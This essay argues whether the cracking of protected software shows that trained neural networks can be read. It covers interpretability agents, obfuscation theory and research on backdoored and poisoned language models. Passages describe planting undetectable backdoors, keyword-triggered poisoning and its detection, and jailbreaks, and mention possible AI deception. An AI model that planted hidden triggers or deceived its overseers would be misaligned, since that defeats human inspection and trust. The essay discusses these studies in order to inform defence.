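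The stronger agents usually started from a sensible guess but failed to test it properly, because they planned incomplete experiments or wrote code that didn't run. Only 52 per cent of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded. Models released since then would probably do better, but if an agent can't test its own guesses, a person has to do that work.

Comparing an agent's explanation with a published one can also mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found deeper problems behind apparent agreement with human explanations. An agent may remember the published analysis, so Khan and colleagues left out two well-known tasks.

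### What a whole model might cost

At these prices, a company could afford to label every feature in a transcoder as large as Haiku's. Labeling thirty million features would cost about $180,000 at $0.006 each, or about $705,000 at $0.0235 each.

Many of the labels would probably be wrong or too vague. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Haiku, they compared each feature's activity with every sum in the range they tested, and found that they had made many mistakes when labelling the features from examples of text. For example, they had thought that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5. Nobody has a similarly complete set of cases for checking a feature that seems to be about harmful requests.

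Even accurate labels would only describe the features individually. To explain the whole model, researchers would also need to know how the features affect each other across all prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues found most of those general connections hard to understand. Researchers would also have to explain the attention patterns and whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Nobody has published an estimate of what this additional work would cost.

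## Does the fall of protectors show that trained networks can be understood?

Researchers have often compared a network's weights with a compiled program, but apparently nobody has published a comparison with programs that somebody protected on purpose. The comparison made here therefore has to start by assembling the hopeful argument:

1. Experts design protectors to make programs hard to read, and attackers regularly defeat them.
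2. Nobody designed trained weights to be hard to read.
3. Something that nobody designed to be hard to read is easier to read than something that experts did.
4. So researchers who make a comparable effort will be able to read trained weights.

The argument only works if defeating a protector involves reading the code behind it, and often it doesn't.

### Defeat without understanding

Writing the hypervisor bypass for Denuvo didn't require learning what a game's protected code calculates, and Heumann probably hooked Hogwarts Legacy without reading most of its code. Even someone who disables a licence check mainly needs to find where the program uses the result. With the `check` function from the start of this account, he can make the program continue whatever the function returns, without learning that x and y must add up to 8.

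Jailbreaking a language model is like cracking protected software. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to withhold. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic has to defend its models against jailbreaks, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that there are a huge number of ways to do this and that people can only discover them by trying. Someone who finds one has beaten the developer's protection but still knows almost nothing about the model's weights, so beating a protection does not show that the system can be understood.

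Analysts have far fewer recorded successes at reading protected code than at cracking it. VMPredator recovered exact formulas for programs of 20 instructions, and most other published attacks recovered a short function or one run of a longer function. If a comparable effort on networks brings comparable success, researchers should expect to explain short pieces of behaviour on particular inputs. They can already do that with circuit tracing, at least partly, for about a quarter of the prompts tried, so this version of the argument gives little reason to expect further progress.

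Language models may improve the analysts' record. The security company Elastic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a crackme, a small practice program for code-breakers, protected with the academic tool Tigress. It found that language models can defeat various levels of obfuscation, but that heavy obfuscation sharply raises the time and computing they need. It also found countermeasures that take little effort and exploit the models' limited context (the amount of text they can take in at once), their spending caps and their tendency to take shortcuts. Trained weights would also strain a model's context and budget because there are so many of them.

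### What cryptographers have proved

The customer's processor has to be able to run the protected code, but cryptographers have proved a narrower claim than that every protector must eventually be cracked.

An ideal obfuscator would turn a program into a virtual black box: anyone holding the file could learn from it only what they could learn by running it on inputs of their choice. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; the full version of a 2001 paper) proves that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

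The proof constructs programs whose code reveals a secret. A simplified version uses two secret 128-bit numbers, a and b. Program C returns b for input a and 0 for any other input. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

An outsider who can only send inputs to C and D will almost certainly see only zeros. To get anything else out of C, he would have to guess one number out of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. To get a 1 out of D, he would have to write a program that returns b for a without knowing either. But someone who holds the files can feed C to D and get a 1, however heavily the obfuscator has disguised them. If C always returned 0, D would return 0 instead. Someone with the files can therefore learn something that an outsider can't learn by testing, and no obfuscator can prevent this, because the disguised programs still have to work.

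Barak and colleagues then combine such pairs into single programs whose source code anyone can reconstruct from any working version. The reconstruction takes roughly the square of the program's running time. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing power and only has to hide one bit of information.

The theorem also holds for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, under widely believed assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A threshold circuit consists of units that add up their inputs and switch on if the total is high enough, so it closely resembles a simple neural network. Rewriting a program as a network therefore doesn't exempt it from the theorem.

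The theorem still gives little support to the hopeful argument. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and they leave open whether a weaker but still useful kind of obfuscation is possible. They showed that no method can hide some programs, but this doesn't settle whether anyone can read a particular game's licence check or a particular trained network.

One weaker kind is indistinguishability obfuscation. It applies to two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input. After obfuscation, nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell which of the two an obfuscated program came from. For example, these two lines always give the same answer:

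```
return ((x + y) ^ 6) == 14;
return (x + y) == 8;
```

XORing a number with 6 gives 14 only if the number is 8. If the developer pads the second line to the size of the first, an indistinguishability obfuscator has to hide which version he wrote, and therefore whether the number 6 appeared in it. It doesn't have to hide that 5 and 3 pass, since anyone can find that out by running the program. It also doesn't have to hide anything that every equivalent program of that size would reveal.

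For years, researchers could build such obfuscators only on assumptions invented for the purpose, several of which others broke. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) builds one from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied and used for other purposes.

One of the four is learning with errors. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers 3 and 5, and all arithmetic starts again from 0 at 97. Someone publishes the equation

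10 × 3 + 20 × 5 = 130, which becomes 33

but adds a small random error and prints 34. With two exact equations, a schoolchild could work out the secret. With many unknowns and a small error in every equation, nobody knows a fast method. Another of the assumptions concerns a similar problem in which most equations are exact and a few are badly wrong. The other two concern hidden exponents in certain algebraic groups, and very simple circuits that stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random.

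If those problems are as hard as Jain and colleagues assume, nobody can break the guarantee in a realistic time. But the method is far too slow to use. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* quotes Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, saying that cautious settings give expected running times longer than the lifetime of the universe. Even a fast version wouldn't protect a game by itself, because a cracker could leave the obfuscated check alone and make the game ignore its result.

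Commercial protectors are fast enough to use on selected functions, but their makers offer no comparable proof that the code is hard to read. Their defeats show how long practical, unproven methods last against attackers. No such theorem establishes how hard ordinary trained weights are to read, so the proofs don't much help either side of the argument over whether trained networks can be understood.

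### Did anyone design the weights to resist?

The cracking of software protectors does not show that ordinary trained networks can be understood. Training adjusts a network only to reduce its error, not to make its workings either hidden or clear.

A trainer can also make weights opaque on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in certain simple kinds of network that no efficient test can find, even with access to the weights and training data.

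A backdoor is a hidden condition that makes a network misbehave, such as a secret word in the prompt. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) found a limit on how well an attacker can hide a backdoor. It applies when the attacker plants the condition only by adding examples to the training data and labelling which of them should set it off. If the network can learn the condition from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. If the condition is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way.

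Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With an easy secret condition, the attacker and the defender improved together as they got more examples. With a condition based on a problem much like learning with errors, neither did better than chance. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the limit because their attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training rather than with the labels.

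This offers limited reassurance because the defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, and an auditor usually doesn't have any. Repeating the training gives the defender a second network that recognises the condition, but he may be no more able to read that network than the first, in which case he can block the trigger but can't describe it.

Training might also produce concealment that nobody asked for. Amodei thinks it's possible that AI systems will develop an ability to deceive people on their own, though he writes that nobody has seen solid evidence of this outside artificial tests. If they did, it would still be true that nobody designed the weights to resist analysis, but that would not help with the models people most want to check.

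### Is accidental opacity easier to read?

An obfuscated program is plainly harder to read than an unobfuscated version of the same program. *The Impact of Obfuscations on ML-Based Decompilation Improvement* explains that compilers throw away variable names, types and comments because the processor doesn't need them. This makes reverse engineering slow even when nobody has tried to hide anything. Anyone reading an obfuscated program has to deal with both that loss and the obfuscation.

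The same reasoning doesn't work when comparing two different kinds of thing, because something designed to be unreadable can be easier to read than something that wasn't. The scribes who used Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, were probably keeping accounts, not secrets, yet scholars still can't read it more than a century after archaeologists found it. German engineers and officers went to great trouble to make Enigma messages unreadable, but Allied codebreakers were reading many of them during the war.

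Barak and colleagues remark, partly as a joke, that any programmer knows "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". Programmers work to keep their code readable because they and their colleagues will have to change it later, but training a neural network includes no such effort.

It isn't clear what "easier to read" would mean for objects as different as trained networks and protected software. Barceló, Monet and colleagues note in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that people often call linear models more interpretable than deep networks, although the field lacks a principled way to compare different classes of model. If researchers can't formally compare two kinds of model, any claim that weights are easier or harder to read than VMProtect's bytecode is only an impression.

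Some people have used trained networks as obfuscators. TrustedSec's *On the Possibility of Obfuscating Code Using Neural Networks* describes work from 2014 by Ma and colleagues, who trained networks to imitate the conditions on which a program acts. An analyst who opens such a program finds a table of weights where the condition used to be. A developer at TrustedSec, a security company, was building a tool to hide malicious code in a similar way. He was still finding out whether the idea was promising, so this isn't evidence that it works for long. But he and Ma's group evidently thought trained weights would be hard enough to read.

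The most direct evidence comes from a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute in November 2026. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds of small network. One kind was much easier to read than the other, although neither was designed to resist reading.

Networks of the first kind were never trained. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra appears to have planned a strategy and translated it into weights, much as a compiler translates source code into a binary. About 4 per cent of the weights were nonzero, and the units that determined the moves behaved like on-off switches.

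Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then each translated the network back into Python in about four to six minutes. They could use software to analyse the weights but weren't allowed to run the network. Both Python programs made the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Both models also found that the network's moves don't depend on the bricks. It only predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there.

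An earlier project had some success with the same idea. A tool called Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, and *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* reports that a model trained to reverse the process recovered equivalent code for 73 per cent of the compiled transformers.

The other kind of network learned by trial and error, as game-playing networks usually do. Goworek and colleagues trained these networks on three games they had set up, so that Astra couldn't have seen the weights before. Astra worked out where things were on the board. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes. When shown a less-trained network that used only six of the holes, it found exactly those six.

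But Astra mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, the player has to stand still to hit a mole, but Astra treated stepping on the mole as enough. In another game, it did not detect that the spaceship was firing the hazards the player had to dodge. A simple heat map of the first layer's weights shows a person much the same layout, so Astra may not have been reading anything deeper than that.

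The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models could use software to analyse the written network, whereas Astra had to read the trained ones as plain text. The project was also short, with only a few runs per task. Still, the large difference suggests that the most important factor is whether there was a program to recover, and that how hard somebody tried to hide it may matter less.

Another test used small language models with 190 million weights. The researchers had poisoned some of them so that a certain keyword made them write gibberish. Astra was given one clean and one poisoned model and had to pick out the poisoned one. It was right in all ten runs when the poisoned data had been mixed in throughout training, and in seven out of ten when the data came only at the end. Random guessing would get at least seven right about one time in six.

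Astra never found the keyword or described what it did. In the ten successful runs, it pointed to a few rare symbols that it took to be the trigger. The traces of these symbols probably came from the gibberish, which contained them. Astra reached the right verdict with the wrong explanation, so in a sense it had produced a crack.

### Five differences

| | Protected program | Trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
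| Human-written original | Source code, which the protected version still has to match | None |
| Meaning of the instructions | Public for x86; undocumented for the invented processor, which has a few hundred instructions at most | Public arithmetic, but nothing says what any weight is for |
| Size | Usually a few functions | Up to hundreds of billions of weights |
| Visible sign of success | The game starts | None for the network as a whole |
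| What the analyst has to show | One way past the protection | For a guarantee of safety, something about every input |

Somebody wrote the protected function, so a readable version exists, even if the analyst never recovers it. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, explains that developers turn a training objective directly into weights and that there was "never anything like source code in the middle". Researchers who look for a readable description of a network are therefore hoping that one exists.

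Goworek and colleagues give a reason to doubt that trained networks can always be understood. They asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without any training. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and other features, and its networks were right 49.6 per cent of the time. A much simpler method, which compares each image with the average image of each digit, scored 82 per cent, and a trained network of the same shape scored 96.7 per cent. Perhaps a better programmer could do better by hand. But the trained network's rules may be too many and too intricate for anyone to write down, in which case even a perfect translation of its weights would be hard to follow.

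It is easier to learn what the instructions mean in a trained network than in a program protected by VMProtect. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares a network's weights to a compiled binary and its architecture to the virtual machine that runs it. Analysts of a VMProtect-protected program have to work out a secret interpreter before they can understand the bytecode, whereas a network's interpreter is short, often public arithmetic that is the same for every network with that architecture.

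The difficulty is identifying the variables. As Olah points out, a line such as `y = x + 5` means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. In an ordinary program, most bytes in memory hold one thing each, partly because processors work most efficiently that way, so an analyst can often tell where one variable ends and the next begins. In a network with superposition, one neuron helps store many unrelated things. Olah says a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but he finds the thought of a program without coherent variables "terrifying".

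The task is also far larger for a network. A network with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, about 50,000 times as much as the largest file that VMProtect produced in the tests described earlier. Olah replies that a compiled operating system is also very large, and that people can often understand such programs eventually. But programmers divided the operating system into parts with separate jobs, so an analyst can study one part and ignore the rest. A network may have parts like that too, but training doesn't guarantee it.

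Crackers also know when they have finished, because the game starts and keeps running. Interpretability researchers can check individual claims almost as clearly, but they can't tell how much they have missed. For example, they can replace the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California and see whether its answer changes as predicted.

That matters because a language model has far more possible inputs than the network that adds on a clock. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, so nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them.

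Olah answers that reverse engineers face the same problem and solve it by reading the code. Someone who reads `x + y` knows what the program does for every pair of numbers without trying any of them. Olah is right that this could work for networks in principle, but the description would have to be both correct and complete, because a dangerous exception could be in any part nobody has explained.

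Someone who only wants to prove that a model is dangerous has an easier job, similar to a cracker's, because a single bad input is enough. The history of protectors is therefore more encouraging for people who look for faults in a model than for people who want to certify that it has none.

### Where the analyst of weights is better off

A trained network has no built-in defenses against being inspected or changed. Denuvo and VMProtect check for debuggers and for changes to their own code, and they can shut the program down if they detect either. A researcher can pause a network at any layer and change any number, and the network will still run when resumed.

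A language model's weights and architecture also contain everything it needs to turn a prompt into an answer, whereas the unbroken programs in the Aspire challenge relied on a server. This helps only people who have the weights. Anyone who buys a game gets a copy of the protected program to attack, but most users of a commercial language model never receive its weights and have to rely on the company's own researchers to study it.

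Experiments on a network are also easy to repeat, since the researcher can restore exactly the same state each time. If one run takes a tenth of a second, a single machine can test 864,000 changes a day. That is plenty for testing a particular idea but far too few for a blind search. The 30 million features in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs, and testing them all at that speed on just one prompt would take about 1.4 million years. Gradients help by estimating the effects of many small changes at once, though these estimates can be misleading for large changes.

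Researchers can also practise on networks with planted behaviours, much as Li and colleagues ran VMProtect on small programs of their own. Goworek and colleagues suggest that networks written by language models, with a description of every unit, could also serve as test cases. A tool that works on such networks may still fail on ordinary ones, as the contrast between the Breakout and Whac-A-Mole networks shows.

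Developers of neural networks can make the next version easier to read, whereas attackers on Denuvo must work with whatever Irdeto releases. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* describes two responses to superposition: extracting the features from an ordinary network after training, or designing an architecture that discourages superposition from the start. OpenAI's sparse networks attempt the second approach, but they need too much computing power for a company to build its main product that way.

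Trained networks also have no counterpart to Irdeto, which studies each new attack on Denuvo and changes the software to stop it. AI companies replace their models every few months, and researchers may then have to train new transcoders and label new features. But the companies make those changes to improve the models, so old methods are more likely to keep working than a cracker's tools are after an update designed to defeat them.

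### What people conclude from the comparison with binaries

Olah takes the analogy between weights and binaries seriously, but he expects reading weights to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. He warns against expecting short explanations or a fixed recipe. He uses the analogy mainly to decide where to start, which is with the variables.

Olah also uses the comparison to argue that the work is worth doing. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he imagines that somebody had found a mysterious binary on the internet in 2012 that could do what today's networks do, and says everyone would have rushed to reverse engineer it. That is a good reason to try, but it doesn't show whether they would have succeeded.

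Amodei, borrowing a phrase from Olah, describes AI systems as "grown more than they are built". People set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that results. Still, in 2025 he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

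Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate, researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of them. He also promises less than a complete reading of the weights. A partial reading could reveal a problem, much as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how every cell works, but it could also miss one.

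Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from nearly the same description and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes modern AI as grown, not crafted, because engineers understand the process that adjusts the numbers but not how the resulting numbers produce what the system does. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of more powerful systems. On their view, the cracking of Denuvo would be little comfort, because crackers can fail many times before they succeed, whereas a mistake about a sufficiently powerful AI might leave nobody alive to try again.

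Other critics doubt that researchers should aim for full reverse engineering. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes that aim as a complete specification of what a network computes, perhaps as pseudocode. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that a large model may not compress into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. The digit experiment is consistent with their argument, but one small test can't confirm it.

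Neel Nanda's change of direction is harder to dismiss, because he led the analysis of the network that adds on a clock. In late 2025 he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they had moved away from that ambition and towards more limited methods they could test on practical problems. The professional hackers in the Aspire experiment made a similar choice when they left a protection in place and looked for a way around it.
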